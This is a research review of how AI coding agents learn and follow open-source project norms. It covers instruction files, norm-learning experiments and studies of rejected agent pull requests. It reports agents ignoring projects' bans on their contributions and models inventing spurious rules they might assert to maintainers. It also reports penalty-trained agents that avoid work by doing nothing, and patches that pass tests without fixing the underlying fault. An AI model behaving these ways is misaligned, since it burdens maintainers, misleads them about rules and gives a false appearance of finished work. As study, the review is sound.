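RepoNorm took about nine minutes to prepare each folder. Agents that used one consumed about a third more tokens (the units of text that models process) and took a quarter longer. The extra time and tokens may not be worthwhile for an operator who sends a project one small fix, unless others share the folder. The folder also goes out of date as the project changes.

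### Do agent instruction files work?

Most projects that write norms down for agents use a simpler method, an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file. Experiments on these files seem to conflict if one doesn't distinguish between whether the agent's code works and whether the agent follows the norms.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such files. They ran each agent with no file, with a model-generated file, and with the developers' own file. Neither kind of file significantly changed how many tasks the agents solved, although the developers' files did better than the generated ones. Generated files raised costs by 20 percent or more, and developers' files by up to 19 percent.

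*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result for Claude Code and Codex over 288 runs. With the project's context file, Claude Code's success rate rose from 53.3 to 55.6 percent and Codex's fell from 58.8 to 56.9 percent. Khatri read the near misses and found that the agents had lacked skill at the task, not facts about the project. But with only 17 tasks, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

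Evidence on how AGENTS.md files affect running time and token use is less consistent. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports shorter running times and fewer output tokens when a file is present. The effect probably depends on the file's contents, since a file that requires more testing will make an agent do more work.

The experiments measured whether the code worked, so their results don't count against using the files for norms. They also suggest that the files change how agents work. In Gloaguen and colleagues' runs, agents used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Part of that difference may arise because projects whose files mention uv already depend on it. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite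 3.7 times per attempt without the warning and 2.4 times with it, although that result comes from four tasks.

Studies that measured compliance directly found that giving agents the rules helps but isn't enough. In Dang and colleagues' benchmark, agents still broke about a third of the rules when a local file supplied them. In Yang and colleagues' runs, quoting a ban in AGENTS.md had little effect on whether agents refused.

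According to GitHub, AutoGPT's maintainers first wrote their instructions for agents in CLAUDE.md files, but Copilot and Codex ignored these, so the maintainers moved the text to AGENTS.md files and pointed Claude to them. They put each file beside the code it covers. They also worded the test plan in their pull request template so that it triggers a "skill", an instruction file that an agent loads when the file's description matches the task. As a result, an agent that set out to fill in the test plan started the application and tried the change.

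Agents began to follow AutoGPT's template after the maintainers warned that they would close any pull request that ignored it. GitHub's account doesn't separate the effect of that warning from that of moving the instructions. At first, the maintainers also put AGENTS.md files everywhere, but this drew agents' attention to irrelevant material, and the maintainers concluded that a bad file is worse than none.

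### Who should write the file?

A program can draft the file, but maintainers should decide what goes into it, because only they can say which habits are requirements. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's output for 278 expected sections with what developers had written on the same subjects. The model fully preserved the developers' intent in 19.4 percent of the sections, partly preserved it in 61.2 percent, and left out the remaining sections. GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models, but a partial match is hard for anyone except a maintainer to notice, because the text reads well and only a condition or an exception is missing.

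*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) proposes a simple way to add rules to the file. An engineer who receives a review comment asks whether the same mistake could plausibly happen elsewhere. If so, the comment becomes a rule, and the team settles any conflict with existing rules when reviewing the change. In an open-source project, the person who receives the comment is often an outsider, who could suggest the rule but should leave the decision to a maintainer.

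Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that an agent's instruction file include only what the agent needs and can't find in the project's README, such as unusual conventions. By that standard, a pull request template, a changelog rule or a limit on AI use would belong in the file. The file would leave out the project's layout, which didn't help their agents find the relevant code any faster.

One instruction file is better than several, because separate files can give agents different guidance. Shanto and colleagues examined 386 pairs of matching sections from projects with more than one instruction file and found that 16.1 percent gave different guidance. In Dawarich, an application for tracking location history, AGENTS.md tells agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, while CLAUDE.md requires Biome, so two agents could follow their instructions and format the same code differently.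 *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) reports that most projects avoid this by making one file point to the other. Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md since September 2026, which removes the main reason for a second file.

Maintainers also need a way to remove rules. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites research in which 78 percent of developers reported changing their rules to correct an AI's errors, most often by adding a prohibition. Later maintainers can hardly tell whether such a rule is still needed unless someone recorded the reason for it. Zarzycki found that 74 percent of the directives in these files give no reason. Tsuchida and colleagues' results suggest that adding a reason doesn't reliably make agents follow a rule more often, so it may be best to keep reasons short and write them for the people who maintain the file.

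### When a project has no file

An agent will usually find no instruction file. Of the 22,854 popular and active repositories in Zarzycki's census, 26.3 percent had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in their main directory. The share was 59.6 percent among the 89 repositories with the most stars and 13 percent among projects written in C. Smaller projects, which the census left out, may well have these files less often.

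When norms are scattered or unwritten, the agent or its harness has to collect them itself. A sensible order is to read the contribution guide, any AI policy and the pull request template first, then the configuration of the automated checks, and then the code around the planned change. RepoNorm automates most of this, but it can analyze source code only in Python. It also doesn't read pull request discussions, so it would miss a rule that maintainers have stated only in reviews.

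ContribAlign, the program in *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short*, takes comments from a project's 50 most recent pull requests, keeps the expectations that recur, and combines them with the project's settings and documents to revise its contribution guide. Ten graduate students compared its revisions for 20 projects with the original guides and three simpler automatic versions, and chose ContribAlign's in 33 of 40 cases. The students could judge whether a guide was clear and agreed with the project's files, but none had contributed to the projects before, so they could not judge whether the maintainers would endorse it. The researchers advise maintainers to review the revised guide before adopting it.

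An operator can keep such a draft for private use without anyone's approval. But an agent should ask the maintainers before submitting it to the project as a new AGENTS.md, because they would have to check every line and keep it up to date. The agent should also distinguish written requirements from guesses, as RepoNorm's labels do, and avoid telling a maintainer that the project "requires" something it has only inferred from a few functions.

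## Can an agent learn norms from how members behave and react?

RepoNorm gets its norms from a project's files. Successful newcomers on Freenet and Python also learned by watching, sometimes for months, how established developers treated other people's proposals. An agent that learned this way could join a project whose maintainers had never written down their norms.

### Normative competence

Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell call this ability normative competence. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they define it as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions. A sanction is any response that penalises a behaviour, such as criticism, mockery or exclusion, so closing a pull request can be one.

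Suppose a maintainer closes an agent's pull request with the words "not like this". The agent has to recognise the disapproval, work out whether the cause was the new dependency, the missing test or the long description, and change that one thing next time. Attributing the disapproval to the right cause is usually the hardest step.

Competence is different from compliance, which means following the norms. An agent could correctly predict that maintainers will close its pull request and submit it anyway. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, some agents kept their contributions after a message about the project's ban, so they didn't comply even though they had the information they needed.

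A group's norms can be inferred from its behaviour even when nobody has stated them. If members often do something and nobody punishes them, the group permits it. If they avoid something that would benefit them, the group probably forbids it. For example, outsiders may regularly get typo fixes merged without opening an issue, but never submit a feature without opening one, even though skipping it would save them time. An observer could reasonably conclude that features need an issue and typo fixes don't.

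### Why researchers test with silly rules

It is hard to tell whether an agent has learned a norm or already behaved that way. For example, GPT-5.5's habit of running tests happened to satisfy most of the verification rules in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing norms so arbitrary that a model couldn't have learned them in training.

In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule "silly" if one person's obedience brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. In their example, Awá men in Brazil smoke every part of an arrow, including the feathers, and use only dark feathers. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. A robot that learned only the steps that make an arrow work would break the community's rules. The rules aren't silly to the Awá, who associate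 bright feathers with spirits and ancestors.

Silly rules may also be useful to a group. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, groups with many silly rules that were easy to follow were more likely to survive when members wrongly doubted that others still punished violations, because each extra rule gave members another chance to see enforcement. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Some software conventions might work similarly. A correctly formatted commit message does little for the code, but it gives a maintainer an easily checked sign that the contributor has read the guide.

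### A newcomer in a café

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a language model into a grid world, a map of squares laid out like a café. The model is the newcomer among six to ten agents, and the others follow a script. It has to reach a target, such as the counter or a chair, and then leave. At each step it moves one square or waits.

A hidden norm applies to everyone. Agents are physically able to break it, but a red X then marks the offender for one step, where all the others can see it. There are 50 norms in four families:

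| Family | Norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes one step left, then straight away from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange agents leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right |

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step it chooses a move and writes down its current belief about the norm. At least one scripted agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer can see another agent get a red X. Li and colleagues then hold the newcomer's last belief fixed and test it in new episodes, three in the café and three in another layout, such as a pharmacy. The shortest route in each test breaks the norm, so the newcomer can't comply by luck.

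The main measure is joint success, the share of test episodes in which the newcomer reaches both goals and never breaks the norm. Compliance alone would be a poor measure because a newcomer that stood still would score perfectly. Task success measures only the goals reached, with half credit for reaching one of the two.

| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layout | Task success, café |
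|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |

Four smaller open-weight models scored between 0 and 3.3 percent in the café.

When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success rose from 44.0 to 90.7 percent, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm rather than being unable to follow it. Coding agents have more trouble following project rules given in a file, perhaps because around twenty rules apply at once instead of one.

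The 88 percent figure for humans counts only the best result on each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people attempted each one. Li and colleagues used the best result because they wanted to check that people could solve the tasks at all. The figure is therefore not an average, and it doesn't show how a typical person would compare with Claude Opus 5.

### Learning from one's own mistakes, but not from other people

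The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after they saw somebody else get a red X, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Most of the human participants said they relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol formed the hypothesis that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another social group. Other agents made 173 such moves between steps 40 and 96, and none drew a sanction (a red X). Each was evidence against the hypothesis, but the model kept it until step 96, when one of its own moves drew a sanction.

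The harness may have contributed to the failure, because it showed the model only the ten most recent steps, plus up to five older ones that had involved a sanction. Behaviour that drew no sanction therefore dropped out of view sooner. But memory alone doesn't explain the failure, because 173 moves in 56 steps is about three per step, so roughly 30 counterexamples would have been in view at any time.

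The stronger models improved quickly for about 50 steps and then levelled off, still breaking the norm and being sanctioned. They also invented rules. Of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43 percent were spurious and another 29 percent only restated the instructions. In one case it correctly worked out the shape of the queue but also invented an exit route and several areas to avoid. In NormGym, an invented rule does the newcomer no harm unless it interferes with the task. But in a software project, an agent might tell a maintainer or another contributor that the rule exists.

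### A debate with a hidden entry requirement

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested the same ability with text. A small model, Gemma-3 4B, joins two agents debating difficult multiple-choice questions. Each agent answers, reads the others' reasoning and revises its answer over three rounds. The newcomer gets more questions right when it can read the others' reasoning, so it has an incentive to fit in.

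The two established agents follow one of 48 arbitrary norms, such as ending every message with "(end)" or writing "drendal" instead of "and". If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, the established agents answer only "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often as the 50 questions go on.

A newcomer that had only a memory of its last ten debates almost never followed the norm, even with a version of Claude Sonnet in place of the small model. Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a separate component that edits the newcomer's draft before it goes out. They tried four designs:

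- Direct Edit rewrites the draft to resemble past conversations, without stating any rule.
- Infer + Edit writes down a rule and then applies it.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each established agent believes the norm to be, and updates the estimates after every debate.
- Contrastive compares messages that followed the norm with the newcomer's own messages that drew a refusal.

Direct Edit, which makes the edit without first inferring the rule, did best on average, following the norm 61.4 percent of the time. Infer + Edit's results depended heavily on the model, with scores of 63.3 percent for Gemma 4 31B, 11.9 percent for GPT-5 Nano and 5.9 percent for Qwen3 8B.

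Success also depended on the type of norm. The modules followed norms that required inserting a symbol or phrase 60.8 percent of the time, but norms that required using a word an exact number of times only 17.2 percent. Some of these failures were probably in execution, since writing "true" exactly twice in a long answer takes care even for someone who knows the rule. Results can also differ widely between equivalent norms. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B began its messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62 percent of the time when that was the norm, but followed the same norm for "zorbax" only 1.6 percent of the time.

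Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents personal quirks that nobody enforced. The modules that were best at following the norm also copied the most quirks. In one debate, the norm was to include a lightning symbol. The module identified it, but also described a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish" as required.

Copying everything is sensible if it has no downside. To give it one, the researchers limited the newcomer to 200 words and chose long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. With Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying even when it hurt their performance. They contrast this with research on children, who also imitate pointless actions but do so less when imitation has a downside.

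The models failed in much the same way in both experiments, although they ignored other agents' behaviour in NormGym and copied it too readily in the debates. They could pick up a visible pattern, but they didn't use the evidence to work out whether anyone enforced it. A newcomer who noticed that one established agent never used the star, and still got replies, could have dropped it from the list.

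One result in NormGym is more encouraging. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the scripted agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100 percent on six of the eight. However, it already found these norms easy, and a red X immediately marks the move that broke the norm. A closed pull request is more like the feedback "No response.", which applies to a whole message, so the newcomer has to guess which feature caused it.

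### Inferring norms with probabilities

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, describe a learner that does use other agents' compliance. It assumes that everyone shares some set of norms while also pursuing their own interests. It starts with a list of 68 candidate norms, gives each a low probability, and updates that probability after every action it sees:

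P(norm | action) ∝ P(action | norm) × P(norm)

The learner compares how likely the action would be if the norm existed with how likely it would be otherwise. In the experiment, agents collect apples in a shared environment. An agent that walks past an apple on someone else's land gives up a reward, which suggests that a norm forbids taking the apple.

This can work quickly. Suppose the learner gives that norm a 5 percent chance and estimates that an agent would pass the apple 90 percent of the time if the norm existed and 20 percent of the time if it didn't. After one agent passes the apple, the probability rises to 19 percent. After two more do so, it reaches 83 percent. If a fourth agent then takes the apple, it falls to about 37 percent. The learner reaches these figures without breaking the norm or seeing anyone punished.

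The learner picked up most of the five active norms within 300 steps, whereas trial-and-error methods can need millions. It found 83 percent of the real norms, but only 32 percent of the norms it accepted were real. Some of the extras were near-duplicates of real norms, and others were accidents of the environment. For instance, the agents kept the river clean, so nobody ever moved while it was very dirty, and the learner inferred that moving at such times was forbidden.

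The learner also missed a real obligation. Farmers had to pay the agents who cleaned the river but had trouble catching up with them, so the learner often observed no payment, which counted as evidence against the norm. A software project could mislead an agent in both ways. The agent might infer that a Python library forbids Rust files when nobody has wanted to add one. It might also infer that changelog entries are optional because many contributors forget them, even though maintainers care about them.

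No one can list every norm a software project might have, which limits how directly this method applies. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a language model could supply the initial guesses. A coding agent might then propose norms from the guide and past reviews, and have an ordinary program count the evidence, because such a program wouldn't overlook 173 counterexamples.

### Does training help?

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of their norms and tested it on the other 17. The best version was trained both to choose permitted moves and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. Its joint success rose from 0 to 13.7 percent, or 7 of 51 test episodes.

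Training the model only to judge moves raised its accuracy at judging them from 53.4 to 79.9 percent, but joint success stayed at zero. The model had learned to recognise violations when asked, but didn't use that skill to discover a norm. Even the best version barely changed its beliefs after watching others. Because the model is so small, these results are weak evidence of what similar training would do for a much larger one.

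Penalties alone can teach an agent to avoid acting instead of following the norm. Li and colleagues also trained simple game-playing networks from scratch, for a million steps on each norm. Without penalties, one type of network completed the café task every time, with 6.7 percent joint success. With penalties for violations and collisions, joint success rose only to 8.0 percent and task success fell to 10.7 percent, because the network spent more than half its steps waiting. Developers who trained a coding agent mainly on refused pull requests might similarly get an agent that avoids refusals by not contributing.

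### Software projects give weaker signals

Sanctions in NormGym are immediate, public and consistent, but in software projects they are often none of these, and many refusals come without an explanation. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) reports that 67.9 percent of a sample of rejected agent pull requests had no clear feedback about the reason. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that 228 of 600 rejected agent pull requests had received no meaningful human attention.

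In the debate experiment, silence always meant that the newcomer had broken the norm, but on GitHub it may have an unrelated cause, such as the maintainer being on holiday. Suppose a project leaves unanswered 70 percent of pull requests that break its norms and 60 percent of those that follow them. An agent that initially saw a 50 percent chance that it had broken a norm should raise that estimate to only 54 percent after getting no answer. If it treated the silence as a sanction and looked for a cause, it would probably infer a norm that the project doesn't have.

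Even a clear rejection may have nothing to do with norms. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) sorted 353 rejected agent pull requests by cause. About 36 percent showed a visible technical failure, 31 percent were rejected for reasons that weren't the agent's fault, and the rest had too little evidence to classify.

An agent may also learn little from having a pull request accepted. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 9.6 percent of agent pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9 percent of human ones. An agent shouldn't conclude from such a merge that a maintainer checked and approved its habits. The same study found large differences between repositories in whether agent pull requests get any response, so an agent can't assume that silence means the same thing in every project.

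A red X appears in the same step as the violation, but a review may arrive days later, after the agent's session has ended. The harness then has to store what happened and retrieve it at the right time. *Learning to Commit* (2026) describes such a memory. It keeps lessons about a project and supplies the relevant ones for each new task, so that the agent's code fits the project's naming and its maintainers' preferences.

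The most serious difference is that an agent's mistakes in a real project make work for maintainers. The models in NormGym learned mainly by breaking the norm themselves, which affected no real people. If a coding agent learned that way, a maintainer would have to read and refuse a pull request for each lesson. If a hundred operators ran agents with separate memories, the maintainer might have to teach the same lesson a hundred times.

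Software projects have a large advantage over both experiments because maintainers can explain their reactions. A maintainer can state the rule, as in "please add a changelog entry," whereas a red X or "No response." leaves it unstated. Agents can act on such explanations, as GPT-5.3-Codex did when Yang and colleagues pointed out missing checks. An agent can also read years of them in public reviews of other people's pull requests before it submits anything.

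An agent can also make its mistakes in private by attempting issues that the project has already closed. It could write a patch without looking at the accepted fix, then compare it with the merged patch and the maintainers' review comments. This would turn other people's reviews into corrections of the agent's own work, which is the kind of evidence that the models in NormGym used best.

To avoid copying quirks, the agent should check whether outsiders have had pull requests merged without them. If the last 30 merged pull requests from outsiders all include a test, and 11 have an emoji in the title, the project doesn't require the emoji. The test may be a norm or just a common habit. A refused pull request in which a maintainer asked for a missing test would show that it's a norm. If there isn't one, including a test is still the safer choice.

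## How should an agent choose a task and limit its change?

An agent that knows all of a project's norms can still waste the maintainers' time by fixing something nobody needs fixed or by sending more than they can review. More than half of the reasons unsuccessful human contributors gave for their rejections were about whether the project wanted the change at all.

### Good first issues come with a mentor

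Issues labelled "good first issue" seem like an obvious place for an outsider to start, and human newcomers did well with them in the most active GitHub projects, though often with help. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers?*, examined 48,402 closed good first issues in 947 repositories. They defined experts as the top 20 percent of a project's contributors over the previous year, and newcomers as people who had made fewer than three commits.

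Experts commented on nearly 70 percent of these issues. Typically, one expert wrote two comments. When an expert responded to a newcomer, half of the first replies came within 8.5 hours, but one in ten took more than 56 days.

Newcomers contributed successfully more often when an expert took part, but they were less likely to stay with the project. Neither result shows that mentoring was the cause. Tan and colleagues counted experts' comments on the resulting pull requests as participation, so newcomers who got far enough to submit one had more chances to hear from an expert. Experts may also have spent more time on newcomers who were struggling, who may have been the most likely to leave anyway.

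Good first issues are also scarce. They made up about 1.3 percent of all issues even in these repositories, which were chosen because they use the label most. LLVM and Firefox reserve theirs for people who are learning. A mentor quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) complains of contributors "monopolizing the simplest 'good first issues' in the repo". An agent should therefore leave these issues alone unless the project invites agents to take them. A confirmed, unassigned bug without the label is a better choice.

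### Do small changes fare better?

Turzo and colleagues found that human newcomers' smaller changes are usually more likely to be merged. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* cites studies of human pull requests that also relate merging to the contributor's track record, the reviewers' workload and automated testing. These influences overlap, since a trusted developer is more likely both to attempt a large change and to get it merged.

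Most pull requests were small before coding agents existed. A 2014 study of 166,884 pull requests in 291 projects found that the typical one had a single commit and changed two files, and that projects merged about 85 percent of the total. The researchers also read 350 closed, unmerged pull requests and found that problems of coordination and communication mattered more than defects in the code.

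### Who sends the agents' pull requests?

The high merge rates that some studies report for agents mostly describe people who already belonged to the project. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared 567 pull requests generated with Claude Code with 567 human ones. Projects merged 83.8 percent of the agent pull requests and 91.0 percent of the human ones. The researchers matched each agent pull request with a human one by the same author in the same repository, and dropped 176 that they couldn't match. Everyone in the comparison had therefore also submitted work to the project without an agent. The median time to merge was just over an hour in both groups, which is fast for a newcomer's work.

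The gap between the two groups may also be smaller than it looks. To find enough matches, Watanabe and colleagues went back ten months for the human pull requests. Of the 238 human pull requests from the same weeks as the agents' work, 87.0 percent were merged. By a rough calculation, chance could easily produce the remaining three-point difference.

*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) divided the 1,701 developers behind 9,427 agent pull requests into 390 "core" and 1,311 "peripheral" ones. Even the peripheral developers had experience with pull requests, because the study excluded anyone who had opened none before 2025. Some were also project insiders, since they merged agents' work, which requires write access. They were more likely than core developers to merge it without running any automated checks.

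The largest collection of agent pull requests, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), doesn't establish who uses agents either. It contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents up to August 2025, and it lists the balance between newcomers and experienced developers as a question for future research. Most studies use the part covering projects with more than 100 stars, which has 33,596 pull requests.

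*Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) sampled about 112,000 pull requests made from June to August 2025 to repositories with any number of stars. Three-quarters of those from OpenAI's Codex went to repositories with no stars, and half of the merged ones were merged within about 30 seconds. Many of these pull requests probably came from people adding an agent's work to their own projects.

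The closest thing to evidence about strangers comes from Afroz and colleagues, who followed 294 popular projects from 2023 to 2025. They fitted a model to the first two years and compared its projection for 2025 with what happened. For people who submitted only one pull request or issue to a project, the merge rate was 18 percent lower than projected, a fall from roughly 50 percent to 40. For repeat contributors, it was 3.5 percent lower.

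Afroz and colleagues attribute the decline to AI, but they didn't identify which pull requests were written with it. The same decline would appear if maintainers had grown stricter with strangers. The extra volume from one-time contributors was small, at about 25 pull requests a week across all 294 projects, but the count left out accounts marked as bots, so it would miss an agent that submits under its own bot account.

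### How merge rates vary by agent and task

Two studies calculated merge rates from the popular projects in AIDev. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* included open pull requests in the total, while *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* counted only merged or closed ones.

| Submitted by | Merged, of all | Merged, of those no longer open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.6% |
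| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.3% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 55.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 55.0% |
| Humans | – | 82.6% |

These figures don't rank the agents by skill. Popescu and colleagues point out that Copilot can open a draft pull request by itself, whereas Codex opens one only after a person approves. Codex's operators therefore discard some of the bad work before anyone else can see it. Claude Code's rate of 71.3 percent is also well below the 83.8 percent that Watanabe and colleagues found, although both figures exclude open pull requests. The two samples differ in their projects and who submitted the work.

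Agents' merge rates are no reason for an agent to avoid bug fixes, although they seem to contradict the evidence that bug fixes were the safest choice for human newcomers. Projects merged 64 percent of agents' bug fixes, which is below average, compared with 84 percent of documentation changes and 55 percent of performance improvements. But 40 percent of the fixes came from Copilot and Devin, which have the lowest merge rates overall. Codex, Copilot and Cursor each had a slightly higher merge rate for fixes than for new features.

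### Are agents' changes too large?

Agents' pull requests are often larger than human ones. In Popescu and colleagues' sample, the median human pull request changed about 60 lines and the median one from Claude Code changed 376, though Codex's were about the same size as people's. In the same study, developers rewrote more of the agents' code than of the human code in the three weeks after it was merged. The agents' work may have been worse, or it may have gone into newer projects where all code changes quickly.

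The size of an agent's pull request is only weakly related to whether a project merges it. In the data from *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, a randomly chosen unmerged pull request has more changed lines than a randomly chosen merged one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if size were unrelated to merging. The paper also states that each additional line lowers the odds of merging by about 1%, but its model implies a reduction of about 0.3% per thousand lines. The comparison of pairs is the better guide because the model handles a few enormous pull requests badly.

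Agents also combine purposes in one change more often than humans do. Watanabe and colleagues found more than one purpose in 39.9 percent of the Claude Code pull requests they classified and 12.2 percent of the human ones. The most common combinations paired tests with a feature, a bug fix or a refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). Many projects require contributors to supply tests, so a fix and its test still make up a single concern. Renaming variables in six unrelated files as well would add a second.

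Pull requests are rarely recorded as rejected because of their size. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, reviewers or pull request authors gave size as the reason for 8 of 545 rejected agent pull requests, seven of them from Claude Code, and none of 109 rejected human ones. If agents and humans had the same underlying rate, all eight would still be agent pull requests about a quarter of the time.

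### Failures of code and failures of choice

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* identified why 334 agent pull requests were rejected. The choice of task was the problem more often than the code was. Of the 334, 142 duplicated work in another pull request and 24 added a feature the project didn't want, while 133 had faulty code, which usually failed the project's automated checks.

Some of those duplicates may not have been mistakes. One was closed because another pull request had combined several related changes, which is normal when people work together. Humans also duplicate work. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, other work had replaced 15.6 percent of the rejected human pull requests and 9.2 percent of the rejected agent pull requests. Most rejections in both groups had no explanation, so the true shares could be quite different.

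Other failures fit neither category. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 23 rejections to the agent's provider, for example because Copilot had reached its usage limit. Some people also open pull requests only to see what an agent will do, or to run a project's automated checks. This is harmless in their own repositories, but in someone else's, a maintainer has to read the pull request before closing it.

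A change that fixes only a symptom is harder to classify, because the code may pass every test. Suppose the library that prints "60 minutes" uses the same faulty comparison to decide when hours become days. An agent could add a special case for 3,600 seconds and pass the test from the issue, but the library would still print "24 hours" where it should print "1 day". The maintainer would have to notice this, refuse the patch and explain why. An agent can reduce this risk by finding the line that causes the fault and trying other inputs that pass through it.

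### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests whose title or label contained a term such as "slop" or "ai spam". After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests, the earliest from July 2024.

The numbers stayed low until autumn 2025, with 13 in September and 50 in October. They reached 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, and stayed near that level through July, when the data ends. Part of the rise may reflect the spread of the word "slop", since the data leaves out maintainers who used another term or closed bad pull requests without a label.

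Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any, and two of them, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click, accounted for 42 percent of the total. The burden can be heavy for projects that use these labels.

Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests, or 0.6 percent. This rate doesn't apply to AI contributions in general, because a maintainer who labels a pull request as slop has usually already decided to reject it. Half of the unmerged ones were closed within about six and a half hours. Their authors disclosed AI use at the start in 13.9 percent of cases, and in another 1.6 percent after a maintainer asked.

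The median size of these pull requests was 37 changed lines in two files, so keeping a change small isn't enough to make it welcome. Two-thirds linked to an issue, but a link doesn't help much if the issue is assigned to someone else or the maintainers are still discussing what to do about it.

Raskin and colleagues recorded the reasons maintainers gave, sometimes more than one per pull request. The table sorts their 24 categories into rough groups and leaves out reasons given by bots.

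| What the maintainer objected to | Mentions | Most common examples |
|---|---|---|
| The change itself | 316 | Made no sense (122), didn't fix the underlying problem (64) |
| Broken rules or missing proof of testing | 296 | AI policy (141), contribution guide (88) |
| The choice of task | 264 | Pointless (92), duplicate (76), speculative (46) |
| The contributor, or signs of AI | 248 | Looked AI-generated (117), author's profile (82) |
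| The size of the change | 37 | Too large or too small |
| No reason given | 439 | |

About a quarter of the pull requests the paper examined (439) received no explanation, although the paper says most did not, and 339 of those 439 came from Transformers and Click. When maintainers gave an explanation, they objected to the choice of task nearly as often as to the change. A "speculative" change tries to fix a fault that never occurs in practice, or adds a feature that nobody had discussed. An agent that scans a project for possible bugs, as MJ Rathbun's operator reported telling it to do, is especially likely to propose fixes for faults that never occur.

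The reasons maintainers give for rejecting a pull request may not be their real ones. A maintainer who distrusts a pull request on sight might look for a broken rule to cite, because a broken rule is easier to defend as a reason than an instinct.

### Four habits, and the evidence for each

None of these studies randomly assigned agents to follow a habit or ignore it, so none of the following advice has causal support.

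The best-supported recommendation is to check for existing work. The agent should search before it writes any code and again just before it submits, since someone else may have fixed the problem in the meantime. It should also check whether the issue is assigned and whether the maintainers have agreed on an approach. The evidence is testimony, but it comes from both maintainers and contributors and recurs in several samples. It is also hard to doubt that checking helps, because a project has no use for the same fix twice.

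The case for asking before a large change rests mainly on what maintainers want. Afroz and colleagues surveyed 229 open-source practitioners, of whom 62 percent said their projects were likely to require contributors to clarify their plans or get permission before review. 71 percent were likely to close submissions without review if they had obvious warning signs, such as a drastic rewrite or missing approval. The weak correlation between a change's size and refusal also supports asking first, but no study shows that doing so raises the chance of acceptance.

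The evidence also doesn't establish a number of changed lines above which an agent should ask the maintainers first. A reasonable substitute is to ask when the planned change would be larger than most of those the project has recently merged from outsiders. Many projects forbid AI-written comments, so the operator may have to write the question.

The advice to keep one concern per change is supported by correlational evidence about size but only by testimony about focus. Watanabe and colleagues counted the purposes of pull requests but didn't report whether those with several were refused more often. They do mention a large one that was closed "in favor of smaller, more focused PRs". If a maintainer might reasonably accept one part of a change and refuse another, the parts belong in separate pull requests. Tests, documentation and a changelog entry for a fix belong in the same pull request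 as the fix.

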